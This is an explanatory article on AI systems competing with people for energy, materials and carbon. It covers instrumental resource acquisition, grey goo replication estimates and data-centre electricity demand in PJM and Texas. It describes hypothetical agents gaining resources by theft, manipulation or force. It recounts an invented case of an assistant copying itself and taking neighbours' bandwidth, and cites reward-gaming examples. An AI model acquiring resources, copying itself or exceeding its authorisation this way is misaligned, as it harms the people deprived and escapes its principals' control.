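# Competition between AI and humans for carbon, energy and materials, and the ownership of money by AI

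## What it means for AI and people to compete for resources

Competition between artificial intelligence and people for resources is a subject in AI safety, and increasingly in economics and law. It concerns the physical inputs that both computers and people depend on: electricity, metals, land, water and, in more speculative accounts, the carbon in living things. It also concerns money, which can buy most of these. Part of the subject is ordinary industrial economics, since companies already buy power and equipment in bulk for data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Most of it, though, is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software, machines or payments. The agents in question, which nobody has built yet, would gather resources for purposes no person had given them.

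Writers on the subject often describe AI systems as "wanting" things. This can simply mean that a system reliably picks the actions that lead to some outcome, and need not imply feelings. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that the standard worry requires machines to be very good at tasks that help in gaining power, but does not require them to be conscious or have humanlike desires.

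### Rival resources

A resource is rival when one user's use makes it unavailable to another. A kilogram of copper in a transformer cannot also be in the wiring of a house. Mathematical proofs and software are not rival, since any number of people can use them at once, although the computer that runs the software is rival.

Rival resources differ in how long one user keeps them from others. Electricity that powers a processor turns into heat and can't power another. The copper in a transformer can be reused once someone scraps the transformer, perhaps decades later. A building doesn't use up the land under it, but it prevents others from using that land for as long as it stands.

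Rivalry alone does not produce competition. Two people in a field breathe different oxygen molecules, and neither goes short. Two users compete when both want the resource, when supply cannot grow fast enough to serve them both, and when one's use excludes the other's. For a rival resource this comes down to simple arithmetic. Let H be the quantity that people want over some period, A the quantity that AI systems or their builders want, and S the supply. There is competition when

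H + A > S.

A hypothetical town can generate 100 megawatts of electricity, and its homes and shops need 70. A new data centre needs 50, which leaves the town 20 megawatts short until someone builds another power station. If that takes four years, the town and the data centre compete for electricity during that time. If the data centre has its own solar farm, they may not compete for electricity at all, but they may compete for the land its panels occupy.

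S in that inequality depends on time, because people can mine more copper and build more power stations. A claim that AI will compete with people for something is therefore incomplete without a date or a rate of growth. H has to mean what people would use at the old price. If a family turns off its electric heating because the bill has doubled, measured demand falls and the town's supply may fully meet it, even though the family has lost electricity it would have used at the old price.

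### Who the competitor is

The complaint that "AI is taking our electricity" can describe three quite different situations.

In the familiar situation, a company buys power, chips, cooling water and land to build and run a data centre for AI. People at the company decide what to buy. A household whose electricity bill rises as a result is in much the same position as a household near a new aluminium smelter. Of the three situations, only this one involves large quantities of resources today.

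An AI agent can also spend money on an owner's behalf. For example, someone might give an agent a monthly budget to keep a shop's website running, and the agent would rent extra computing capacity whenever visitors arrived. The money and the purpose belong to the owner, whom lawyers call the principal. Such agents exist, but they buy far less than data-centre builders do.

Agents could also act for goals of their own, which no principal chose and perhaps none would approve of. Such goals could arise by accident. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and adjusts to score better. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. First, the score can reward the wrong thing. One system, trained on a boat-racing game with points as its reward, steered in circles collecting points and did not win the race. Second, a system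 can learn something from a sensible score that carries over badly to other settings. Researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they were no use.

It can be harder than these descriptions suggest to tell whether an AI is serving its owner or some other goal. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about how courts could tell one AI agent from another, opens with an invented case set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in other companies' agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his network has been running over nearby access points, including a defence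 contractor's. He had agreed only to a faster connection, and no person decided that the AI agents should provide it by taking bandwidth, a rival resource, from his neighbours.

Arbel and colleagues go further and argue that today's AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, because they form their own subgoals from training, instructions and accumulated memory. Even if they are right, an AI agent that collects energy or metal on an industrial scale for its own ends is still hypothetical.

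Who is responsible for the loss depends on which competitor caused it. A regulator can deal with the company as usual, and a court can look for a shopping agent's owner. For an agent that no human effectively controls, Arbel and colleagues think the law would have to act on the agent directly, for instance by confiscating its funds, which is possible only if it has some.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

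The systems in the boat and shield examples learned to gather a particular thing. Most fears about competition rest on a more general argument, that resources help with almost any goal, so an agent will gather them whatever it is ultimately trying to do, even if it doesn't value copper or electricity for their own sake. This is called instrumental resource acquisition. Similarly, a student who hasn't decided whether to become a doctor, a baker or a violinist still has good reason to save money.

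Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the argument its best-known early form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. It identifies several "drives" that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so designers who know about a drive can try to prevent it. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. He argued that having more of these helps with almost all goals, and that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

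Omohundro's recurring example is a robot that values only winning chess games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that the robot needs computing power to choose its moves and would play better with money for chess books and tutors, so its goal gives it a reason to acquire both. Nothing in the goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. A system that gets a resource early can also use it for longer and keep others from using it. The second advantage exists only because the resource is rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others.

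Omohundro expected the same motives to have some good effects. A system that benefits from energy also benefits from better solar cells or working fusion power, and from wasting less of what it has. In the inequality above, an agent might raise S as well as A.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim, along with self-preservation and better technology. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that most people file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it; they file because not filing would get in the way of other things they care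 about.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) might keep acquiring resources beyond the computers it needs to run. It could always use more matter and energy to run faster or longer, build backups, or strengthen its defences, and he argued that such projects could use up more than one planet. An agent might keep acquiring resources even if its goal had a natural stopping point. If told to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then count them repeatedly, because each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. If acquiring resources had no downside for the agent and it had nothing better to do, it would go on acquiring them to run more checks.

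The argument depends heavily on that "if", and Bostrom himself limited the argument in other ways. Expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn raw matter into something useful. The same may be true of an agent among rivals of similar strength, particularly if it starts late and others have already claimed everything within reach. His strongest conclusions concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rival or opposition.

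Money is special among these aims because it can buy most of the others. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system built to prove theorems, which could spend money on research assistants or on computing power to search for proofs. Arbel and colleagues base a legal proposal on the same observation, which they call the resource constraint thesis. They argue that AI agents need money and energy for whatever they are trying to do, and above all computing power, without which they cannot run. Omohundro warned about this dependence, but Arbel and colleagues think the law can use it to influence AI systems, because they could lose resources they need.

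### Seizure and purchase

If other people already hold what an agent needs, Omohundro wrote, the agent will have a motive to take it "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade is purchase, in which the holder willingly gives up the resource for something in return. Theft, domination and murder are seizure, in which the agent takes the resource without the holder's consent. Seizure need not be violent, and an agent that runs its programs on a stranger's computer has seized computing time even if the stranger never notices. Manipulation falls somewhere between purchase and seizure, because the holder agrees to the deal but would have refused if they had understood it correctly.

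An agent with no scruples would choose between these routes by comparing what each would gain it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which to study agents of this sort. They divide the universe into n regions, each in some state s, and let the agent's total utility be the sum of what it gets from each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

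In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent assigns its resources to regions at every step. The resources in a region determine what the agent can do there, and its actions may consume resources or produce more. The agent follows whichever feasible plan leads to the highest final utility, U. Suppose people live in region i and the agent is indifferent to what happens there, so that Uᵢ is the same whatever it does. Suppose also that some project in the region returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the agent would otherwise gather nothing from the region, and has the starting resources to spare, adding the project never leaves it worse off. The agent can then use any resources it gains to carry out better plans elsewhere. So in the model, an agent that is indifferent to people has no reason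 to leave their region alone. Agents in the model also trade and cooperate only for as long as doing so brings them more than taking resources by force or other means.

To seize a resource, an AI agent has to overcome whatever protects the resource, but it does not need anyone to recognize its claim. To buy one, it needs control of some money and a seller who will accept its payment. If someone challenges the purchase, the agent can keep what it bought only if a court treats the purchase as valid. Whether an AI system can own money, rather than only spend it, therefore matters a great deal for purchase and hardly at all for seizure. Ownership also determines who gains from a purchase. When an agent buys a power station with its owner's money, the power station belongs to the owner. If the agent could own the money, it would also own the power station and its future earnings, which it could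 spend on the next purchase.

An AI can also seize one resource and use it to buy another. For example, a chess robot could rob a bank to pay for a tutor.

### The claim as a chain of premises

People who argue about AI risk often set their arguments out as numbered steps, as AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* does, so that a critic can say which step fails. The claim that AI will take the resources people live on comes out like this:

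1. Some AI agents will have goals that more resources would serve, and nobody will have successfully counteracted the tendency to gather them.
2. The resources they gather will include ones that people depend on, such as energy, metals, land and living matter. (The extreme version adds people themselves, on the ground that human bodies are made of usable atoms.)
3. Supply will not grow fast enough to serve both the agents and the people.
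4. The agents will be able to get these resources, either by seizing them or by buying them.
5. Neither the agents' own goals, nor the cost of taking more, nor law and government will stop them while people still have enough.
6. People will therefore lose resources that they need.

The first premise concerns the goals that real AI systems will have. Bales and colleagues report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals, so what holds for most conceivable goals may not hold for the goals of real systems.

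Premises 4 and 5 mean different things on the two routes. For seizure, the agents must be strong enough to overcome human resistance, and seizing resources must benefit them more than trading for them or looking elsewhere. For purchase, someone on the AI side must have enough money to outbid people, and the purchases must be legally valid. The purchase route doesn't require the first premise, because a company, or an agent faithfully spending its owner's money, can outbid a household just as a machine with its own aims could. So people could still be outbid for resources even if AI systems never turn on them.

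## Carbon: living matter as raw material

In its extreme version, the claim that AI will take the resources people live on extends to the atoms in people's bodies. Writers who make this claim usually have carbon in mind, meaning the element as a building material, as in wood or diamond, rather than carbon dioxide emissions. The carbon would be the feedstock, or raw material, for very small machines.

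Most of the numbers in this debate go back to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which calculated how quickly microscopic self-replicating robots could turn the living world into more robots. Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, called this outcome "global ecophagy", better known as grey goo. He was writing about accidents and deliberate attacks, and barely mentioned AI. His results also apply to robots designed by an AI, because heat, distance and chemistry would limit them in the same way.

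### Why carbon, and why living things

A carbon atom can form four strong bonds, and a lattice of carbon atoms bonded this way is diamond, which is stiff. A gear or an arm a few hundred atoms across needs to be stiff, because heat keeps everything at that scale moving and a floppy arm would put atoms in the wrong places. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose designs Freitas used, therefore worked mostly with "diamondoid" parts, which have diamond-like frameworks.

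"Carbon-rich" is a loose description of these designs. Of the three whose composition Freitas lists, a fine-motion controller is 58% carbon by weight, but a pump and a gear are only 25% and 20% carbon and more than half silicon. Living things contain very little silicon. Designers could also use sapphire, which is aluminium oxide. A forest would then be nearly useless to them, because aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust but only about a ten-millionth of the human body.

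Freitas described living matter as "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy" for machines that do need carbon. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, compared with 320 parts per million in average crustal rock, a ratio of about 700 to 1. Land carries roughly 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre, and each kilogram holds about 10 megajoules (MJ) of recoverable chemical energy. The total, 100 MJ per square metre, is ten times what sunlight delivers there over a clear eight-hour day. Rock has almost no comparable energy source. Its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Freitas estimated that working nanomachines need 100,000 watts or more.

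### How much carbon there is

Freitas inventoried the world's carbon, and later work has changed parts of that inventory. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) provides a proper census of living things. The figure for air below comes from measurements in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), and the remaining later figures come from *The global carbon cycle* (2023), a diagram of carbon stocks and flows. All figures are in gigatonnes of carbon (GtC), or billions of tonnes.

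| Where the carbon is | Freitas's inventory (GtC) | Later figure (GtC) |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 1,100 | 550 |
| Air | 520 | 904 |
| Dissolved in the sea | 38,000 | 37,000 |
| Methane under the seabed | 10,000–20,000 | – |
| Oil | 100–300 | 230 (reserves) |
| Coal | 10,000–20,000 | 560 (reserves) |
| Soil and permafrost | – | 3,100 |
| Crustal rock | about 10,000,000 | – |

The two coal figures measure different things because Freitas included undiscovered coal. His figure for living things was twice the current estimate, which is uncertain by a factor of 1.7.

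Freitas's figure for carbon in the air was wrong even in 2000. Friedlingstein and colleagues convert each part per million of carbon dioxide to 2.124 GtC, so the 362 parts per million that Freitas cited come to 769 GtC. Treating parts per million by volume as parts per million by weight gives his figure of 520 GtC. With the correction, the air holds more carbon than all living things together, whereas Freitas's figures gave it half as much.

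Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all the people alive contain 0.06 GtC, about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in living things. Livestock contain more, at 0.1 GtC, and termites contain nearly as much as people. At the 2024 rate of 10.3 GtC a year, it takes about two days for fossil emissions to put as much carbon into the air as all human bodies contain.

An agent that wanted carbon would have no reason to start with people, because plants contain about 7,500 times as much. The danger to people would come from losing the biosphere. Crops contain about 10 GtC, or about 2% of all plant carbon, and machines that consumed plants indiscriminately would consume crops along with forests. People would starve long before they suffocated. Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would use up only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

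People have already done some of this, mostly without intending to. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began.

### How fast the machines could multiply

Suppose one machine builds a copy of itself, both then build copies, and so on. If every part goes to work as soon as it is finished, the total mass M after a time t is

M = M₀ · e^(t/τ),

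where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the time a machine takes to build its own mass.

Freitas estimated M₀ from the parts the simplest such machine would need. One of Drexler's robot arms contains 4 million atoms and could in theory place a million atoms a second. Two arms, a simple computer and the other essentials come to at least 70 million atoms, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. One arm would take a little over a minute to place that many atoms, and Freitas took 100 seconds as the minimum for τ. By comparison, the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide.

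If all the carbon in the biosphere he assumes ended up in machines, their final mass would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Growing from one machine to that mass takes 76 multiples of τ, or 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. Machines that had to be complete before they could start work would need about 109 doublings, which take three hours at 100 seconds each. Using the lower modern estimate of biomass removes one doubling and shortens either time by less than two minutes, because the time needed for exponential growth depends only weakly on the final mass.

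Freitas also considered arms a hundred times faster, which would cut the total to 76 seconds. He thought this was probably unachievable because such arms would run hot and make more mistakes.

Distance would slow the spread far more. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, machines released at one place would take about 30 days to cover the globe. The time falls with the square root of the number of release sites, so 100 sites would cut it to 3 days, and a million sites, about 20 kilometres apart, to 40 minutes. Freitas concluded that distance is no real barrier. That holds for an attacker who could place a million seeds unnoticed, using aircraft or something similar, but a laboratory accident would start from one site and so take about 30 days.

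Shortages of some elements would also slow replication. The designs are 3.7% to 8% sulphur by weight, but living matter contains only 0.2% and the crust even less. Freitas calculated that gathering enough sulphur might make each copy take up to 41 times as long, or about three and a half days instead of two hours. Nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine could also run short in some designs. Freitas treated the shortage as a limit on speed, but a fixed stock of sulphur also limits the total mass of machines. With a design that is 3.7% sulphur, living things contain enough sulphur for machines weighing about 5% of the biomass, compared with the 23% that the carbon would allow. Any more sulphur would have to come from soil, sea or rock. A designer who knew this would presumably look for parts that need less sulphur, as Freitas suggested.

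### The limit set by heat

Machines also give off waste heat, since nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. The planet can shed only so much of it at a given temperature, and Freitas considered this the tightest limit of all. How tight it is depends on how much energy the machines dissipate for each kilogram they build. Drexler estimated 100 MJ for designs that make no special effort to save energy, and thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory. The figure for plants is about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon.

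Freitas asked how long the last doubling must take if the Earth's average surface temperature is to stay below a chosen level. His simplified Earth has no greenhouse effect and starts at 8 °C. Converted from seconds, his results are:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (a rise of 4 °C) | 19 months | 58 days | 14 hours |
| 27 °C (a rise of 19 °C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
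| 100 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

If machines copy themselves in 100 seconds and dissipate 100 MJ/kg, heat would limit their growth at 27 °C once they had converted about 0.001% of the biomass. Without other obstacles, they would reach that point in under two hours. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months, with heat output at its limit throughout.

The paper's best-known figure is that ecophagy would take about 20 months if it warmed the Earth by no more than 4 °C. Freitas described this as the time for the whole process, but it is the 19 months in the first row, which covers only the last doubling. When heat limits the rate, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the whole process takes about twice as long as the last doubling. Freitas used this rule to get the seven months, and it gives 38 months for the 4 °C case.

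Other, larger corrections shorten the time. Freitas defined the 100 MJ as the energy dissipated per kilogram of finished product, but the times in his table fit a calculation that counts 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, including the 77% that isn't carbon and would end up as sludge. This makes the heat from the last doubling 5 × 10²³ joules, five times what he says burning the entire biosphere would release. If the calculation counts only the finished machines, the whole heat-limited phase takes a little over four months at a 4 °C rise. The newer biomass estimate reduces that to about two months.

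One argument for the longer times is that machines must use energy to take apart the matter they discard, though nobody has worked out how much. The 20 months is a rough figure that could be several times too long, or too short if the machines are less efficient than Drexler hoped.

### Which carbon would go first

The case for expecting machines to consume living things first is that living matter provides carbon with less material to process and less energy. Getting a kilogram of carbon takes a little over 4 kilograms of living matter, but about 36 tonnes of seawater or nearly 5,000 cubic metres of air. The carbon in air and sea is also fully oxidised, like ash, and turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 MJ per kilogram. Plants have already supplied most of that energy from sunlight. On this view, an agent in a hurry would use up the biosphere first, then draw on air and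 seawater, and turn last to rock, which has to be dug up and broken down before it yields anything useful.

The ranking is less secure than it looks, because miners dig concentrated deposits rather than average crustal rock, which holds only about a kilogram of carbon in 3 tonnes. Pure limestone is 12% carbon by weight, about half as rich as living matter, although it supplies no energy. Coal, oil and gas are concentrated and carry energy. *The global carbon cycle* puts their known reserves at 905 GtC, well above the 550 GtC in all living things. An AI system with access to ordinary mines would have little need for forests. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple machines that consumed a single uniform material, such as the asphalt on roads or the rubber in tyres.

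The biosphere would be a minor source of carbon for an agent that wanted a great deal of it. The sea contains about 67 times as much carbon as the biosphere, and crustal rock contains about 18,000 times as much, on Freitas's figure. BBC News' *Scientists estimate Earth's total carbon store* reports that the whole planet holds 1.85 billion billion tonnes, more than 99% of it underground. Even the carbonates in soil hold about five times as much carbon as all land vegetation, according to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

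Large stores of carbon elsewhere would protect the biosphere only if the agent stopped growing or had some reason to leave living things alone, which depends on its goals. If a population of machines had already used 550 GtC, the carbon in the sea would let it double only about six more times.

Taking carbon from elsewhere might not spare living things either. In a scenario Freitas called "gray dust", airborne machines build themselves from the gases in air and run on sunlight. By his figures, they would block the sun after using about 0.2% of the carbon in the air, and their growth would then slow. The smallest workable machines could reach that point in two days, and the plants below would die from lack of light. Freitas also considered machines made of silicon, aluminium and iron that grow on bare rock. Using sunlight collected over all the world's land, these would take at least 2.6 years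 to match his estimate of the biosphere's mass, by which time they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents.

### Whether such machines could work

Bacteria are carbon-based replicators, but nobody has built a machine that eats living matter of every kind and turns it into diamond-like copies of itself. A bacterium digests a limited range of foods within a narrow range of temperature and acidity. Freitas thought a machine without these restrictions would take long, deliberate effort to build and was very unlikely to arise by accident.

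It would depend on mechanosynthesis, building molecules by pressing reactive atoms together at chosen places instead of letting them collide at random, as in ordinary chemistry. The experimental basis is thin. In 1989 Don Eigler's group at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters IBM, at a few degrees above absolute zero. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University removed a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, using mechanical force alone. Both experiments used a vacuum, very clean surfaces and instruments vastly larger than the atoms they moved. No laboratory has announced a machine that can build even one of its own working parts in this way, let alone copy itself. The million placements a second and the 100-second copying time are calculations for designs that exist only on paper.

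Some chemists doubt that the designs could work. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in 2001 that a robot arm's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to fit around a reaction and too sticky to release what they carried. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that enzymes already guide reactions precisely without them. Enzymes do show that molecular machines can position reactive parts. But they work in water and make mostly soft materials, so they are weak evidence that a machine could build diamond from leaves.

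Energy could also run out before carbon does. Burning enough living matter to supply a kilogram of carbon releases about 43 MJ. Assembly at 100 MJ/kg takes more than twice that, and the carbon in whatever the machine burns escapes as carbon dioxide, so it can't become part of a copy. Once the energy stored in the diamond itself is included, only about a third of the carbon could end up in machines without help from sunlight. Freitas accepted that conversion might stop short for this reason, although the unused carbon would still be lost to living things. If assembly took only 10 MJ/kg, the energy in living matter would just about cover the whole conversion.

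Many arguments about AI risk assume that an AI far better at chemistry than any human would overcome these obstacles. It might, but this is conjecture, because the chemistry may not permit a design however capable the AI is, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

### Noticing it and stopping it

Freitas was fairly reassuring, because he thought every version of ecophagy he examined would give early warning. Fast machines would give off heat that satellites could detect, and machines slow enough to avoid this would need years. Regrowth might even keep up with the slow machines if the share of the world's biomass they removed each year stayed below a limit, which he put between 0.4% and 10%.

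Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, replied within weeks on an internet mailing list. His post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), praised the calculations but said he thought they did not justify Freitas's reassurance. The 20-month estimate assumes that the machines stay cool to avoid detection while they consume the world. Finney found this absurd, because people would notice the loss of a city like New York. Machines that stopped hiding could work much faster. He added that designers who cared about stealth would have worked hard to reduce waste heat, so Drexler's figure, which is for machines designed without that effort, is the wrong one to use. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months shrink to about three weeks.

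This last objection is hard to answer, since plants already do better than 100 MJ/kg. But Finney went too far in the other direction when he added that the most efficient machines might finish in as little as 76 seconds. That figure leaves out heat. Even at 0.1 MJ/kg, the last doubling would have to take about 17 minutes to avoid boiling the water in the biomass they consume.

Detection has become much easier since 2000, when Freitas put the threshold for climatologists to notice at once at roughly 4 °C of warming. Friedlingstein and colleagues report human-caused warming of 1.36 °C in 2024 and give that year's average carbon dioxide level to within 0.1 parts per million. If machines burned a tenth of the carbon in living things for fuel, carbon dioxide would rise by about 26 parts per million, more than ten times its increase in 2025. A slow start would be easier to miss, because the yearly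 carbon accounts still fail to balance by around 1 GtC, or about 0.2% of the carbon in living things. Carbon locked up in diamond would never reach the air to be measured, so someone would have to notice the missing trees or the machines themselves.

Finney's strongest criticism was that detecting an attack is much easier than stopping it. Freitas proposed a standing defence of about 10²¹ microscopic robots that would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year and inspect each for 100 seconds. Together, the robots would occupy 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Freitas argued that defenders would have the advantage because they could prepare in advance and because wrecking a complex machine takes less effort than building one. Finney replied that robots able to enter and check every cell safely would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable,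 whereas the attackers in the paper are less efficient than a green plant. The simpler attackers would probably be built before the defence existed.

Freitas recommended a long-term research programme to develop such defences, along with constant infrared monitoring from satellites. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, a measure that would not depend on defenders staying ahead of attackers.

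## Energy: present demand and the limit set by waste heat

Freitas's machines would get their energy from leaves, but the computers that run AI today draw power from the same grids as everyone else. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, produces the most widely used estimates of their consumption. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 (one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours), or 1.5% of the world's electricity, as Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, 17% more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world consumed that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The share falls to 1.5% if it is measured against the 32,402 TWh that power stations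 generated, a figure from Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), because some electricity never reaches a customer.

These totals include data centres that handle email, video and banking. Electricity use at sites built for AI grew much faster, by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The agency also projects that these sites will account for about three quarters of the growth in data-centre electricity use. Together, these projections would imply that AI sites used about 190 TWh in 2025, well under 1% of the world's electricity.

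The IEA first projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. It raised this to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency forecasts total electricity use of 33,600 TWh in 2030, so either figure is about 3% of the total. Data centres would account for roughly a tenth of the growth in world demand between 2025 and 2030, and factories, electric cars and air conditioning for much of the rest.

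The projection could be too high or too low. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But it also estimates that newer uses, such as generating video or running agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

Data centres can cause local shortages even if they use only 3% of the world's electricity, because they cluster and electricity is hard to transmit between continents. Asianet Newsable reports that in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data-centre capacity far exceeds the peak demand the local grid can support.

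### How new demand reaches household bills

PJM Interconnection runs the grid that serves more than 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 US states, including Virginia. Power station owners there earn money for the electricity they generate and for committing to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the price of that commitment in a capacity auction. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity to cover forecast demand plus a reserve, and it pays every accepted station the same price.

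The single price spreads the cost of new demand across all customers. Suppose customers need 100 megawatts (MW), and the most expensive power needed to supply them is offered at $100 per megawatt per day. They pay $10,000 a day. A data centre then adds 10 MW of demand, which has to be met with power offered at $200. The price rises to $200 for everyone, so the original customers now pay $20,000 a day for the same amount of power.

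In PJM, the capacity price across most of the region was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024, and $269.92 for the following year. A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would have paid about $3 a month for capacity in the first year and $25 in the second, if its supplier had passed on the whole auction price.

Prices have since hit a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and the federal regulator. The cap was $333.44 in the December 2025 auction for 2027–28 and $325 in the July 2026 auction for 2028–29 (PJM, 2026). Either price would cost the same household about $30 a month. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, a self-published newsletter by Phillips, reports that PJM simulated the July auction without a cap and got a price of $554.72. At that price, the household would pay about $51 a month.

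A price cap protects households from higher prices but does not add supply. The July auction left PJM 6,831 MW, or about 4%, short of the capacity it wants. PJM says this means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. Once the price reaches the cap, additional demand makes the supply less reliable for everyone on the grid instead of raising the price.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in July's capacity auction, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion in the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Phillips advises caution, since the July figure was preliminary and the monitor's head has argued for making data centres buy capacity in a separate auction. Customers also pay less than the auction totals suggest, because many suppliers own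 power stations or agreed prices in advance.

Data centres can also raise bills through grid costs. A large data centre may need new high-voltage lines, and PJM's rules divide the cost of some lines among states. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents household customers, complained to the federal regulator in May 2026 that the rules charge Marylanders $2 billion for lines built for data centres that are almost all outside Maryland. The office expects this to add about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years. That is about $26 a year for each resident, if businesses pass on their share.

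The IEA has found no consistent connection between data-centre capacity and electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. A power line costs about the same to maintain whether half or nearly all of its capacity is used, so a large, steady customer can reduce what everyone else pays towards a line with spare capacity.

Bills have also risen for reasons unconnected with computing. War in the Middle East disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and wholesale electricity in the European Union and Japan cost over 30% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, the IEA reports. American wholesale prices hardly moved, so the war doesn't explain PJM's capacity prices. But those prices also rose because old power stations had closed and the operator had tightened its rules on how much each remaining one could count towards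 the target. Even on the monitor's figures, customers would have faced more than half the capacity charges without data centres. The case that data centres raised bills in PJM is still fairly strong, because supply there is short and they make up much of the new demand, but the exact amount is much less certain.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Requests to connect came to an estimated 474 gigawatts (GW), compared with a record peak demand of a little over 90 GW for the whole grid (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group review of large projects the same day. It also stopped giving data centres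 and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

Much of the 474 GW was unlikely to be built, because a developer can request connections in several places and build in only one. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the load would not come. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT sorted its queue in September, conditionally placing 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluding 302.2 GW from the review. But the top tier alone would raise the state's record peak by about 70% if it all ran at once.

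Abbott widened the order in September. He told the state's water agency to audit data centres' water use, and on 21 September he halted their environmental permits. He also instructed the utility commission to make data centres pay for all the electrical equipment they need, so that households bear none of the cost (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

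Permits resumed by 16 November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, and a project with a permit still needs a connection to get grid power. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December. The commission's staff had proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay for their own connections and face a minimum bill based on the peak demand they sign up for, which would give developers a reason not to ask for more than they need.

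Building private power stations can only partly get around such a pause. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas generators needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, and gas turbines are in short supply.

### Water, land and who the buyers are

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, which then isn't available to nearby towns or farms. Texas is asking developers about their water use and type of cooling in its audit, as well as noise, subsidies and ownership, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* (2026).

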